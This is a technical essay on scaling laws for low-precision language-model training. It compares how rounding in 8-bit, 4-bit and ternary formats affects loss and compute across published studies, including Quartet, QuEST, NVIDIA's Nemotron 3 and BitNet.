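The loss depends only on N_eff and D, and a developer can get the most of both by choosing the P that maximizes f(P)/P. The budget C multiplies the right-hand side but doesn't change which P is best. A developer with a hundred times more compute should therefore train a larger model on more data at the same precision.

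With the fitted offsets, f(P)/P peaks at about 7 bits, and Kumar and colleagues report an optimum of 7 to 8. The simplified formula gives a peak at 3.7 bits. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how quickly quality collapses at the lowest precisions, where the team had the fewest usable runs.

In the fit by Kumar and colleagues, an 8-bit run has 29 percent more effective parameters and 29 percent more tokens than the best 16-bit run on the same budget. The best 4-bit run would have 4.6 times as many actual parameters as the 16-bit run, but 12 percent fewer effective parameters and 12 percent fewer tokens. The researchers concluded that 16-bit training was probably wasteful. They also warned that training might have to stay at 4 bits or above, because below that models would need to be more than four times larger to keep the same loss.

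They tested the prediction on models with 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters, in floating-point formats from 4 to 32 bits, using the same compute for each. The best precision was close to the predicted 7 to 8 bits. However, the integer-based law began to diverge from the floating-point results at 4 bits, the precision at which a better number format could help most.

The best precision is independent of the budget only if the developer can choose the model's size. If the size is fixed in advance, as in a family of models for different devices, extra compute can go only toward more tokens or more bits. The best precision then rises with the logarithm of the budget.

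At the end of 2024, the evidence favored 8-bit training and suggested that 4 bits was too few. This evidence came from small models and a simple rounding method, and Kumar and colleagues described their trends as suggestive.

### Floating-point formats and the limit on useful data

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single number P with the features of a floating-point format. The team trained 366 models, most with 41 million to 679 million parameters and 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. When they applied the earlier law to these runs, it fitted poorly at the lowest precisions. Their own law leaves N alone and adds a separate term for rounding:

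L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E + R

R = (D^b/N^a) × log2(K) / (h × (X + 0.5)^3.19 × (Y + 0.5)^2.95)

X is the number of exponent bits, Y is the number of mantissa bits, K is the number of values that share a scale, and h is a fitted constant. Exponent bits help slightly more than mantissa bits. Going from the 4-bit E2M1 format to the 8-bit E4M3 format makes R about 80 times smaller. Shrinking the blocks from 128 values to 16 reduces R by 43 percent. The best ways to split 4, 8 and 16 bits were E2M1, E4M3 and BF16, which chips already use.

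The rounding term grows with the amount of data, D. Sun and colleagues interpret D^b/N^a as a measure of how much knowledge the model stores in its parameters. The same rounding error does more harm when each weight stores more. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rounded models after training, but in their law for low-precision training the penalty doesn't depend on D.

More data therefore has two opposite effects. It reduces the loss from finite data, B/D^b, and increases the loss from rounding, R. The total is lowest when the two are equal, and beyond that point further training makes the model worse. For a model with 1 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues estimate that this happens at

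- 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16
- 27 trillion tokens in FP8 (E4M3)
- 0.4 trillion tokens in FP4 (E2M1)

The BF16 limit is far larger than any existing dataset, but the FP4 limit would rule out 4-bit training for most modern models, which train on trillions of tokens.

Later results suggest that the FP4 limit is too pessimistic. For a 12-billion-parameter model with blocks of 16 values, the formula predicts a turning point at about 1.2 trillion tokens and a loss 5.5 percent above BF16 after 10 trillion. NVIDIA's NVFP4 run of that size and length finished with a loss only about 1.5 percent above its FP8 counterpart, even though NVIDIA rounded all six inputs to the matrix products in most layers, while Sun and colleagues rounded only the weights and the backward pass's copy of the activations. But NVIDIA also used Hadamard transforms, stochastic rounding and some BF16 layers, whereas Sun and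 colleagues rounded to the nearest value, so their limit probably describes plain rounding better than it describes 4-bit training in general.

Sun and colleagues also assumed that cost is proportional to bits. They found that the best precision is between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10^21 to 10^31 operations, and that it rises slowly with the budget. Four bits, which was outside the earlier recommended range, is at the lower edge of this one. Their law also implies that a run should start in low precision and finish in high precision, because rounding does more harm as the model learns more. NVIDIA's switch to BF16 late in training, which closed most of the loss gap, is consistent with this.

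### Lost parameters and lost data

Neither law distinguishes between rounding in the forward pass and rounding in the backward pass. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, gave each its own penalty:

L = (A/(N × eff_N)^a + B/(D × eff_D)^b)^c + E

Rounding in the forward pass limits what the model can compute, so its effective parameter count is only a fraction eff_N of the actual count. Rounding in the backward pass makes the updates less accurate without changing what the model can represent, so the model learns as if it had seen only a fraction eff_D of its data. Both fractions are 1 without rounding. Kumar and colleagues tried a law that included both effects, and it fitted held-out runs slightly better, but they chose the simpler version.

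With separate penalties, Castro and colleagues could test which rounding method suits each pass. They trained Llama-style models in MXFP4 and measured both efficiencies, taking eff_D at 800 tokens per parameter:

| Rounding method | eff_N, in the forward pass | eff_D, in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| To nearest | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| QuEST | 0.65 | 0.18 |

QuEST applies a Hadamard transform and then picks the scale that gives the smallest squared error. Its own scaling study found that the best precision was near 4 bits. Of the three methods, QuEST is the best in the forward pass but by far the worst in the backward pass, where a model would need more than five times as much data to compensate, because the forward pass needs small errors while the backward pass needs unbiased ones. Rounding gradients to the nearest value worked better in short runs, but stochastic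 rounding worked better from around 400 tokens per parameter.

Quartet computes all three matrix products of each linear layer in MXFP4, using QuEST in the forward pass and stochastic rounding in the backward pass. Castro and colleagues compared it with four earlier methods on a 30-million-parameter model. At 100 tokens per parameter, Quartet reached a loss of 3.299, while the strongest earlier method, LUQ with 4-bit integers, reached 3.658. Two 8-bit methods that the team adapted to 4 bits ended with losses above 6.5, and the fourth method failed in all but one of its runs.

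Quartet's fitted efficiencies were 0.64 for parameters and 0.94 for data, compared with 0.50 and 0.15 for LUQ. Its parameter efficiency is more than three times the 0.19 that Kumar and colleagues' 2024 law gives for 4 bits. The two experiments used different models and data, so this ratio is only approximate, but much of the penalty in the 2024 estimate seems to have come from the rounding method Kumar and colleagues used.

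### When four bits came out best

The earlier derivation extends to Quartet's law. If a format makes training s times faster, the same budget buys s times as many parameters multiplied by tokens. The best format is therefore the one with the highest value of

s × eff_N × eff_D

Castro and colleagues treat 8-bit training as lossless, so both of its efficiencies are 1. For Quartet, which trains in 4 bits, the product of the two efficiencies is 0.60, so 4-bit training must be at least 1.66 times as fast as 8-bit training to be worthwhile. If halving the bits doubles the speed, as they assume in their main analysis, 4-bit training gives 20 percent more effective compute.

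The measured speedup was smaller. On an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, the linear layers trained up to 1.8 times as fast in MXFP4 as in 8 bits, which reduces MXFP4's advantage to 8 percent. At 800 tokens per parameter, stochastic rounding had a data efficiency of 0.85, which raises the break-even speedup to 1.84 and makes the two formats about even.

The case for 4 bits is stronger when the developer also cares about the cost of running the finished model. That cost depends only on the forward pass, so if a 4-bit forward pass is twice as fast, the model can have twice as many parameters at the same cost. With both the training and running budgets fixed, Castro and colleagues found that a 4-bit forward pass was best for models trained on a lot of data for their size. Extra parameters help such models more than further tokens, which add little.

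With the constants Castro and colleagues fitted and the speedups they assumed, the threshold for a 1-billion-parameter model is roughly 250 tokens per parameter if the backward pass uses 8 bits, and a little over 100 if it uses 4. Many released models are well past both thresholds. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, and Castro and colleagues suggest that 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models like it.

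That conclusion is an extrapolation, because the scaling law was fitted to models with at most 200 million parameters. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check that Quartet was stable, but did not use it to fit the law. In a model of that size, the loss gap could differ from the prediction enough to cancel an advantage of 8 or even 20 percent.

### Why the optimum keeps moving

The rounding method alone can change which format is best. If Quartet also used stochastic rounding in the forward pass, its parameter efficiency would fall from 0.64 to 0.44, and 4-bit training would need to be 2.4 times as fast as 8-bit training to break even. On a chip where 4-bit training is only twice as fast, 8-bit training would be better.

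Newer recipes also differ meaningfully in loss. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained the same 430-million-parameter model in NVFP4 with several combinations of rounding methods. Loss was 1.07 to 1.69 percent higher than with BF16, depending on the combination. Assuming a scaling exponent of 0.05, closing the smaller gap would take 24 percent more compute and closing the larger one 40 percent more. Choices in the forward pass affected loss more than those in the backward pass.

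The hardware matters just as much. For the same model and method, Quartet's advantage over lossless 8-bit training would be 20 percent on the GB200 and 80 percent on the GB300 at NVIDIA's peak rates.

Real chips also support only a few precisions. Kumar and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both assumed that every bit removed saves the same amount, so the optimum in their analyses can be 6 or 7 bits. Blackwell chips run 6-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit, so the practical choice on them is between 8 bits and 4. Kim and colleagues instead gave each format its own speedup, using 1.8 times BF16 for MXFP8, and calculated how many layers should use NVFP4. The answer depended on the speedup they assumed for NVFP4 and, unlike in the 2024 derivation, on the compute budget.

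Theorists have not yet settled which form the law should take. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as still mostly empirical. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyzes a simplified form of training with stochastic rounding and finds that where rounding happens changes both the exponent at which error falls with compute and the best balance between model width and training time. If the same is true of language models, a fixed multiplier on parameters or data can be accurate for small runs but give the wrong precision for large ones.

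## Whether rounding error matters more as training runs grow

Researchers disagree about whether 4-bit training becomes more or less worthwhile as training runs grow. Rounding may act like losing a fixed share of the parameters or data, as Castro and colleagues assume in Quartet's law. If so, a developer can always compensate with a somewhat bigger run, and the extra compute is about the same fraction of the total at any scale. If rounding instead adds a fixed amount to the loss, compensating takes proportionally more compute as runs grow, because the rest of the reducible loss shrinks while the added amount stays the same. Large runs would then need more bits than small ones.

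### An error that training cannot remove

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a law that allows for both effects:

L = (A/(N × eff_N)^a + B/(D × eff_D)^b)^c + ε_f + ε_b + E

The part in parentheses is Quartet's law. The new terms ε_f and ε_b are the errors from forward-pass and backward-pass rounding that adding data or parameters doesn't remove.

A model with a single weight t shows how such an error can arise. Its loss is (t − 1/4)², and the forward pass rounds t to the nearest integer. The best rounded weight is 0, with a loss of 1/16. As in real 4-bit training, the optimizer computes the gradient at the rounded weight but applies the update to an unrounded master copy. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0.5, training goes as follows:

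| Step | Weight t | Rounded weight | Loss | Gradient | Next t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 9/16 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 1/16 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 1/16 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0 | 1/16 | −0.5 | 0.50 |

The weight is then back at 0.5, and the cycle repeats forever. The average loss is 3/16, which is 1/8 above the best possible. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because one step down still cancels three steps up.

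For convex losses, Kim and colleagues also derive an upper bound on this gap. Part of the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The rest depends on the distance between rounded and unrounded weights and on any systematic bias in the gradients, and neither has to shrink. But an upper bound cannot show that a language model has persistent error, and a single weight on a grid of integers is an extreme case. The argument for the new terms therefore depends mainly on how well they predict real training runs.

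### The fit to small models

Kim and colleagues collected results from 375 runs of Qwen3-style models with 280 million to 910 million parameters, trained on 12.8 billion to 35.8 billion tokens. The runs covered every combination of BF16, MXFP8 and NVFP4 in the two passes. The team fitted both laws to part of the data and used them to predict the loss of larger models or longer runs. They did the same with 84 published runs from the Quartet experiments.

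| Runs | Predicted | Squared error, Quartet's law (millionths) | Squared error, new law (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-style | Larger models | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-style | More tokens | 27 | 6.1 |
| Quartet | Larger models | 160 | 14 |
| Quartet | More tokens | 90 | 51 |

The new law was more accurate in all four tests, by factors of 1.6 to 11. Most of the improvement came from the forward term. Removing that term tripled the typical error, while removing the backward term raised the typical error by only 9 percent and improved the predictions in two of the four tests.

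The evidence for a persistent backward error is also harder to interpret. Stochastic rounding is supposed to be unbiased, so according to the theoretical bound it should leave no persistent error in the backward pass. Yet in the fit, plain stochastic rounding has the largest backward error of any method, 0.0215. Kim and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every token budget and format at a given model size, so the fitted error may partly measure gradient noise that a lower learning rate would reduce.

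With the best rounding methods, the fitted persistent error for NVFP4 is 0.0151 in the forward pass and 0.0076 in the backward pass, or 0.023 in total. The total for MXFP8 is 0.0025. NVFP4 raised the loss of the 430-million-parameter model by 0.035 after 12.8 billion tokens, so about two-thirds of that increase would be persistent.

A small experiment can hardly tell persistent error from lost parameters. With the team's constants, removing both persistent terms and lowering eff_N from 0.92 to 0.80 gives the same gap for the 430-million-parameter model. The two explanations separate only in much larger runs:

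| Parameters and tokens | Gap to BF16 with persistent error | Gap to BF16 with lost parameters only |
|---|---|---|
| 430 million, 12.8 billion | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| 3.2 billion, 1 trillion | 1.04% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 0.98% | 0.35% |
| 55 billion, 20 trillion | 0.93% | 0.15% |

In the last row, the BF16 model has a reducible loss of 0.043, and the persistent error is more than half that. Once a BF16 run's reducible loss falls below 0.023, no NVFP4 run of any size could match it.

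### When eight bits would overtake four

The best precision rises with the compute budget in Kim and colleagues' law, but not in Kumar and colleagues'. Kim's team measured budgets in BF16-equivalent operations, so faster operations use less of the budget. If MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and NVFP4 three times as fast, the best choice for the forward pass switches from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at around 10^20 operations. The backward pass completes the same switch at around 5 × 10^22.

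The backward pass keeps NVFP4 longer partly because it does two-thirds of the arithmetic, so lower precision saves more time there. Its persistent error is also about half as large as the forward pass's, and developers can avoid much of the damage by choosing which layers to keep in higher precision. When half of the model's blocks used NVFP4 in the backward pass, keeping the first and last blocks in MXFP8 left 33 percent of the loss gap, while keeping the middle blocks in MXFP8 left 71 percent. In the forward pass, about half of the gap remained either way.

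The largest run in the experiments had 910 million parameters and 29.9 billion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^20 operations. The forward threshold is therefore within the tested range, but the backward threshold is about 300 times larger than the largest run used to fit the law. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used about 40,000 times as many operations as that run, and a frontier run of 10^26 operations would use about 600,000 times as many.

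If the law held that far, NVIDIA should have trained Ultra in 8 bits, unless its chips ran NVFP4 much more than three times as fast as BF16. The thresholds depend heavily on such speedups. When Kim and colleagues lowered the assumed speedup of MXFP8 to 1.6 or 1.4, NVFP4 stayed the better choice up to larger budgets, although the best precision still rose with the budget. The prediction is also sensitive to small errors in the fit, because it compares a persistent error of about 0.02 with a reducible loss that the experiments never came close to reaching.

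### A model where the error still vanishes

*Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, also from October 2026, proves that rounding need not leave a floor on the loss. The theorems concern a two-layer linear network whose first layer is random and fixed. Gradient descent on fresh data trains only the M weights of the output layer. The variance of the data along its jth direction falls as j^(−u), and that direction's contribution to the target falls as j^(−v), with u > v > 1. As in language, the data has a few important patterns and a long tail of minor ones.

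Each training step uses the first layer's outputs, called features, twice. The forward pass multiplies them by the weights to make a prediction, and the backward pass multiplies them by the prediction error to get the gradient. The model rounds the features stochastically and independently for each use, and does all other arithmetic exactly.

The main results are for a final model that averages the weights from all training steps. The paper's simulations use u = 2 and v = 1.5. For those values, the theorems give the following rates when width and training time are chosen as well as possible for each compute budget C:

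| Which pass rounds | Error above the label noise falls as | Compute needed to halve it | Best width grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | C^(−1/6) | 64 times | C^(1/3) |
| Forward only | C^(−1/6) | 64 times | C^(1/3) |
| Backward only | C^(−1/7) | 128 times | C^(3/7) |
| Both | C^(−1/8) | 256 times | C^(1/2) |

Forward rounding leaves the exponent unchanged because it acts like extra noise in the labels. It shifts the prediction by a random amount, and this noise enters the gradient through the exact features. Most of it ends up in the high-variance directions, where later steps correct it quickly. If training lasts long enough to make full use of the network's width, the error that rounding adds shrinks as fast as the error of exact training. Forward rounding therefore makes the model worse by a constant factor.

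Rounding in the backward pass disturbs the features that are multiplied by the prediction error to form the gradient. Because the labels are noisy, the prediction error never disappears, so every step adds new rounding noise. This noise spreads about evenly over all directions, including the low-variance ones, where weak gradients correct it slowly. If training stays just as long, the damage stops shrinking as the network grows. The best response is to use a wider network and train it for less time than would be best with exact arithmetic, so that the error keeps falling, though more slowly.

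The error can still approach zero with a fixed number of mantissa bits in the forward and backward passes, if network width and training time grow in proportion. Stochastic rounding is correct on average, so the typical update points the same way as in exact training. The remaining noise has less effect in a wider network, and averaging the weights reduces it further.

Low precision can therefore be worthwhile at a fixed compute budget if the savings are used for a wider network or longer training. In one simulation, using a single mantissa bit in the forward and backward passes lowered the average error by 9.7 percent at equal compute. That simulation did not meet all the conditions of the theorems, and its error fell faster than the predicted rate of C^(−1/8).

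Even in this model, bigger networks benefit from more bits. Keeping the error within a fixed percentage of the error from exact training requires at least (v − 1)/2 more backward mantissa bits for each doubling of width, and at least (u − 1)/2 more forward and backward bits combined. For the values above, a network 16 times as wide needs one more backward bit and two more bits in total. Adding bits at this rate restores almost the full speed of improvement, because it multiplies the compute needed only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of compute.

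Language-model developers usually keep the final weights instead of an average over the whole run. In the theorems, the final weights need more precision in the forward pass, while averaged weights need more in the backward pass. When a simulation divided five mantissa bits between the passes, error was lowest with four forward bits for the final weights and two for the averaged weights. The result for final weights agrees with Kim and colleagues, under whose law the forward pass should move to 8 bits first. But with a constant learning rate, the final weights keep some error from random sampling even in exact arithmetic, so the proof that error vanishes doesn't apply to them.

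### Why similar models give different answers

Another 2026 analysis, *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, also uses random features, unbiased rounding and averaged weights, but it finds a persistent error. It allows rounding of almost everything, including the data, features, weights and gradients. It compares floating-point-like rounding, where the error is proportional to the size of the value, with integer-like rounding, where the error is the same size for every value.

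Integer-like and floating-point-like rounding both leave a persistent error and reduce the effective amount of data. In the paper's upper bounds, only integer-like rounding also reduces the effective number of parameters, because it adds the same noise to every direction and drowns out the weakest signals. Floating-point-like error shrinks with the signal, so the weak directions remain useful. This may explain why Kumar and colleagues, who used integers, could describe rounding as lost parameters, while Sun and colleagues, who used floating-point numbers, found that an added loss term worked better. The paper's lower bounds confirm the persistent error and the loss of effective data, but not the loss of parameters.

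The two theories differ on persistent error largely because of how the passes share rounded values. In the regression analysis, both passes use the same rounded features. Suppose a feature and its target both always equal 2.5, so the correct weight is 1. Stochastic rounding on the 4-bit grid turns the feature into 2 or 3 with equal probability.

If both passes use the same rounded value x, the average gradient is proportional to

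E[x²] × w − E[x] × 2.5 = 6.5w − 6.25

Training settles at w = 0.96, so the model predicts 2.4 instead of 2.5 from the exact feature. More data cannot fix this, because 0.96 is the best weight for the rounded inputs. If the forward and backward passes round independently, E[x²] becomes E[x] × E[x] = 6.25, and training finds the correct weight of 1.

However, independent rounding is not always better in practice. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* trained a six-layer transformer on 200 million tokens using one mantissa bit, and got a lower loss by sharing the rounded activations between the passes than by rounding them independently. That fits the earlier evidence that 4-bit recipes benefit from consistency between the passes, but the transformer was far too small to show what happens at scale.

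The theories also make different assumptions about evaluation. Kim and colleagues' theory measures the loss of the rounded network, while the two linear theories test the trained weights with exact arithmetic. A developer who trains a model in 4 bits but runs it in 16 could avoid some of the error that Kim and colleagues' theory includes.

Neither linear theory covers the forward pass of current 4-bit recipes, which rounds to the nearest value instead of stochastically. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could cause persistent error. On the standard 4-bit grid, every number between 1.75 and 2.5 rounds to 2. If the numbers are evenly spread over that range, their average is 2.125, so rounding shrinks them by 0.125 on average. The same happens around 4, with twice the error.

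This shrinkage compounds from layer to layer, so it could matter more in deeper models. If each of 100 successive matrix products lost 0.5 percent of its signal, about 61 percent would remain, though normalization layers would restore some of the magnitude. Zhao and colleagues, from Ant Group, switched to evenly spaced 4-bit values, which do not have this bias, and applied Hadamard transforms in all three matrix products. With both changes, the loss gap of a 124-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model fell from 1.73 to 1.39 percent. Most of the gap remained, so shrinkage on the unevenly spaced grid explains at most part of it.

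### Evidence from larger runs

The larger experiments published so far do not settle the question. Zhao and colleagues found that the fitted gap between 4-bit and BF16 training shrank as compute increased for models of 10 million to 324 million parameters, but did not disappear. This is consistent with both explanations, since a gap that approaches a floor also shrinks at first. In their long runs with the improved recipe, the gap was 0.97 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter dense model, 1.85 percent for a 7.9-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 1.39 percent for the 124-billion-parameter one, so size alone did not determine the result.

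The best evidence that the penalty shrinks comes from *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*. The gap was under 1 percent for a model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, and under 0.6 percent for one that uses 8 billion, after 1 trillion tokens. The larger run took about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, close to Kim and colleagues' second threshold. A drop of this size is closer to the lost-parameters calculation, in which the gap falls from 0.56 to 0.35 percent between similar sizes, than to the nearly constant gap expected from persistent error. But these are two upper limits from one model family, and NVIDIA kept the last 15 percent of the network and several sensitive layers elsewhere in higher precision.

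*Nemotron 3 Ultra* tests whether the penalty grows with the amount of data. The BF16 branches that started at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens had average gaps of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.25 percent over their first 5 billion tokens. This counts against Sun and colleagues' law, in which rounding does more harm as training continues. It doesn't distinguish persistent error from lost parameters, because both would produce a roughly constant gap at a fixed model size.

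Other results are easier to explain with persistent error. When Agrusa and colleagues tested different backward-pass methods, the gap grew throughout training. In their trillion-token runs, it also widened when the learning rate fell. A lower learning rate reduces the effect of random gradient noise, but it doesn't make the rounded weights more precise. The widening therefore suggests that forward rounding sets a limit that becomes visible only when other noise is low, though it doesn't show that the limit stays the same as models grow.

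To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to increase model size and data together and hold everything else fixed. A developer could train models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in each of BF16, MXFP8 and NVFP4, using the same number of tokens per parameter. Every run would need the same architecture, data and share of high-precision layers, but its own tuned learning rate. For 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the two calculations above differ by about 0.6 percentage points, roughly ten times the variation that Agrusa and colleagues saw between repeated runs. Extra runs with only the forward or only the backward pass in 4 bits would show where any persistent error comes from, and testing both the final weights and averaged weights would show whether averaging removes it.

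## Training with fewer than four bits

Language models with 1- to 3-bit weights exist, but their developers trained them with much more precise arithmetic. Low-bit weights make the finished model smaller in memory and cheaper to run, but training is cheaper only if the matrix multiplications during training also use few bits. Two-thirds of that arithmetic is in the backward pass.

The term "1-bit model" usually describes only the finished weights. The weights in Microsoft's *BitNet b1.58 2B4T*, for example, are ternary (−1, 0 or 1 times a scale), so each carries log2(3), or about 1.58, bits of information. But the model multiplies these weights by 8-bit activations, so on Blackwell chips the multiplication would run no faster than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic.

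### Master weights and straight-through gradients

An optimizer cannot train ternary weights directly, because a single update is far too small to move a weight from 0 to 1. Most low-bit training therefore keeps a 16- or 32-bit master copy of the weights, as 4-bit training does.

Rounding also makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere. The rounding function is a staircase, so a tiny change in a master weight usually has no effect on the loss. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient for the rounded weight and applies it to the master weight, as if rounding had a slope of 1.

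Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, describe the rule that BitNet-style models use. The scale is the average magnitude of the weights, and any weight smaller than half of that becomes zero. Suppose the master weights are

[0.9, −0.2, 0.1, −0.8]

The master weights have an average magnitude of 0.5, so the forward pass uses [0.5, 0, 0, −0.5]. If each update raises the third weight by 0.01 and leaves the others alone, its rounded value stays at zero for 17 steps. On step 18 the master weight reaches 0.28, just above the threshold, and the rounded weight jumps to 0.545.

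The master copy has to be precise enough to store these small movements. Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-E, a 1-billion-parameter ternary model, on school mathematics with FP32 master weights. They then converted it with the developer's software, which first rounds the master weights to BF16. That rounding alone would have undone 96 percent of the changes from zero to a nonzero value. After conversion, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format fell from 58.8 to 0.8 percent. When format was ignored, the share of correct answers fell only to 47.1 percent. The team had deliberately chosen a very low learning rate, which leaves many weights just past the threshold. At the developer's recommended rate, the conversion made no detectable difference.

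### How much larger a low-bit model must be

In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) rounded both weights and activations to as little as 1 bit each. They trained Llama-style models with 30 million to 800 million parameters on up to 80 billion tokens. The forward pass uses the Hadamard transform and error-minimizing scale that Quartet later adopted. The backward pass modifies the straight-through estimator, which is least accurate for values far outside the grid.

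Suppose a 2-bit grid has the values −3, −1, 1 and 3. Any number between −4 and 4 is within 1 of a grid value, and QuEST passes its gradient through as usual. A 5 would round to 3, an error of 2. The gradient at 3 is a poor estimate of the gradient at 5, so QuEST sets the gradient for the 5 to zero. Because QuEST does this after the Hadamard transform has mixed the weights, each original weight still receives some gradient.

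Training was stable at every precision, including 1-bit weights and activations. The team then fitted a scaling law in which rounding reduces the effective number of parameters. The first two columns below give their results, and the other two follow from them:

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Parameters needed to match BF16 | Parameters × bits, relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
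| 8 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 3.1 |

The third column assumes both models train on the same amount of text. The factor of 50 is rough, since a share that rounds to 0.02 could mean 40 to 67 times as many parameters.

The last column is proportional to the memory the weights need and, if halving the bits doubles the speed, to the time the arithmetic takes. It is lowest at 4 bits and about 22 percent higher at 3 bits. Going from 4 bits to 2 would double the speed but require 4.4 times as many parameters, and going from 2 bits to 1 would require another eightfold increase. A 1-bit model would need three times as much memory as the BF16 model it matched.

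These figures understate training time, because QuEST's backward pass runs in 16 bits. Even if the forward pass took no time, training would be only 1.5 times as fast, so a 2-bit model with 6.3 times as many parameters would take at least four times as long to train as the BF16 model.

The main comparison in the paper is more favorable to low precision because it matches models by memory and gives each one 100 tokens per parameter. It compares a 100-million-parameter BF16 model trained on 10 billion tokens with a 400-million-parameter 4-bit model trained on 40 billion, which takes 16 times as many operations to train. At 1 bit, the same rule would allow 256 times as many. The comparison is reasonable for a developer who needs a small model and can afford a long training run, but it provides little evidence about making training cheaper.

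Much of the accuracy loss comes from rounding the activations. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, 2 bits gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory, and 1 bit was competitive with 3. This helps explain why developers of very low-bit models usually leave the activations in 8 or 16 bits.

### Ternary models

Microsoft trained BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a 2-billion-parameter model with ternary weights, from scratch on 4 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of what NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Microsoft reports benchmark results comparable to those of full-precision models of similar size. But those models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ternary weights on performance.

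The Spectra project trained ternary models with 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters from scratch, and its follow-up, Spectra 1.1, trained models on up to 1.2 trillion tokens. The follow-up found that ternary models gain more from extra data than from extra parameters, as Veldanda (2026) notes in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*.

A closer comparison comes from the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB, which built ternary counterparts of four of its own models. The model card for OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-3B* gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, from which the increase in errors follows:

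| Parameters | Full precision | Ternary | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.7 | 52.0 | 14% |
| 1 billion | 65.3 | 63.4 | 5% |
| 3 billion | 74.4 | 72.3 | 8% |
| 8 billion | 81.3 | 77.8 | 19% |

OpenBMB says the three larger models keep 95.7 to 97.2 percent of full-precision performance. Measured by errors, though, the penalty for using ternary weights grows as model size increases from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Four pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the ternary models also went through an extra training stage called distillation. But the results give no sign that larger models tolerate ternary weights better.

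Training these models in ternary form saved no compute. Each chip performed 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 155 trillion in full-precision training, so the ternary runs were about 4.5 percent slower. According to the model card for OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized*, training keeps full-precision master weights and simulates the ternary values in software. The chip still does ordinary floating-point multiplication, and the rounding adds work.

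Experiments that train both versions from scratch on identical data are mostly small. In Veldanda's transformers, with only about 60,000 parameters, ternary weights raised the loss by 5 to 9 percent in the longer runs. In *TernaryLM* (Nargund and Shukla, 2026), they raised the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of a 132-million-parameter model from 28.3 to 58.4, which is a 22 percent higher loss. That model trained on just 12.9 million tokens, about one for every ten parameters, so neither result is much evidence of how a modern language model would behave.

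The largest ternary language model released by late 2026 appears to be DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026). It has 20 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. The download is 5.3 gigabytes, while the same number of parameters in BF16 would take 40. The model card omits the number of training tokens and whether the weights were ternary from the start. Maple therefore shows that a ternary model of this size can work, but not that developers can train one cheaply.

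### Switching to few bits late in training

A ternary model may be more accurate if most of its training is in full precision than if it is trained in ternary form from the start. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoQ*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, varying how many they used in full precision before switching to low-bit weights. For almost every precision they tested, from 1.58 to 4 bits, accuracy was highest with about 90 percent of the tokens in full precision. With a larger share it fell sharply, probably because the model had too little time left to adapt to low-bit weights.

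The low-bit stage requires more training at lower precision. In tests on several models, accuracy stopped improving after about 10 billion tokens with 3- or 4-bit weights, but only after about 30 billion with 1- to 2-bit weights. The 3- and 4-bit weights changed by 10 to 20 percent from their starting values, while the 1- to 2-bit weights changed by about 40 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with 3 or more bits only has to compensate for rounding errors, while one with 2 or fewer has to relearn much of what it knew.

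This schedule leaves little room to save training compute, because the low-bit stage is just the last 10 percent of the run. Even if that stage took no time, the whole run would be only 1.11 times as fast. *WinQ* (2026) reports up to four times faster convergence when fine-tuning existing models to 1- to 4-bit weights. The same speedup in this stage would save at most 7.5 percent of the total.

The schedule is also the reverse of NVIDIA's, which trains in 4 bits and can switch to BF16 near the end. NVIDIA wants a cheaper training run and can release the model in any format, whereas Liu and colleagues want a model that works with low-bit weights, so the model must adapt to them at the end of training.

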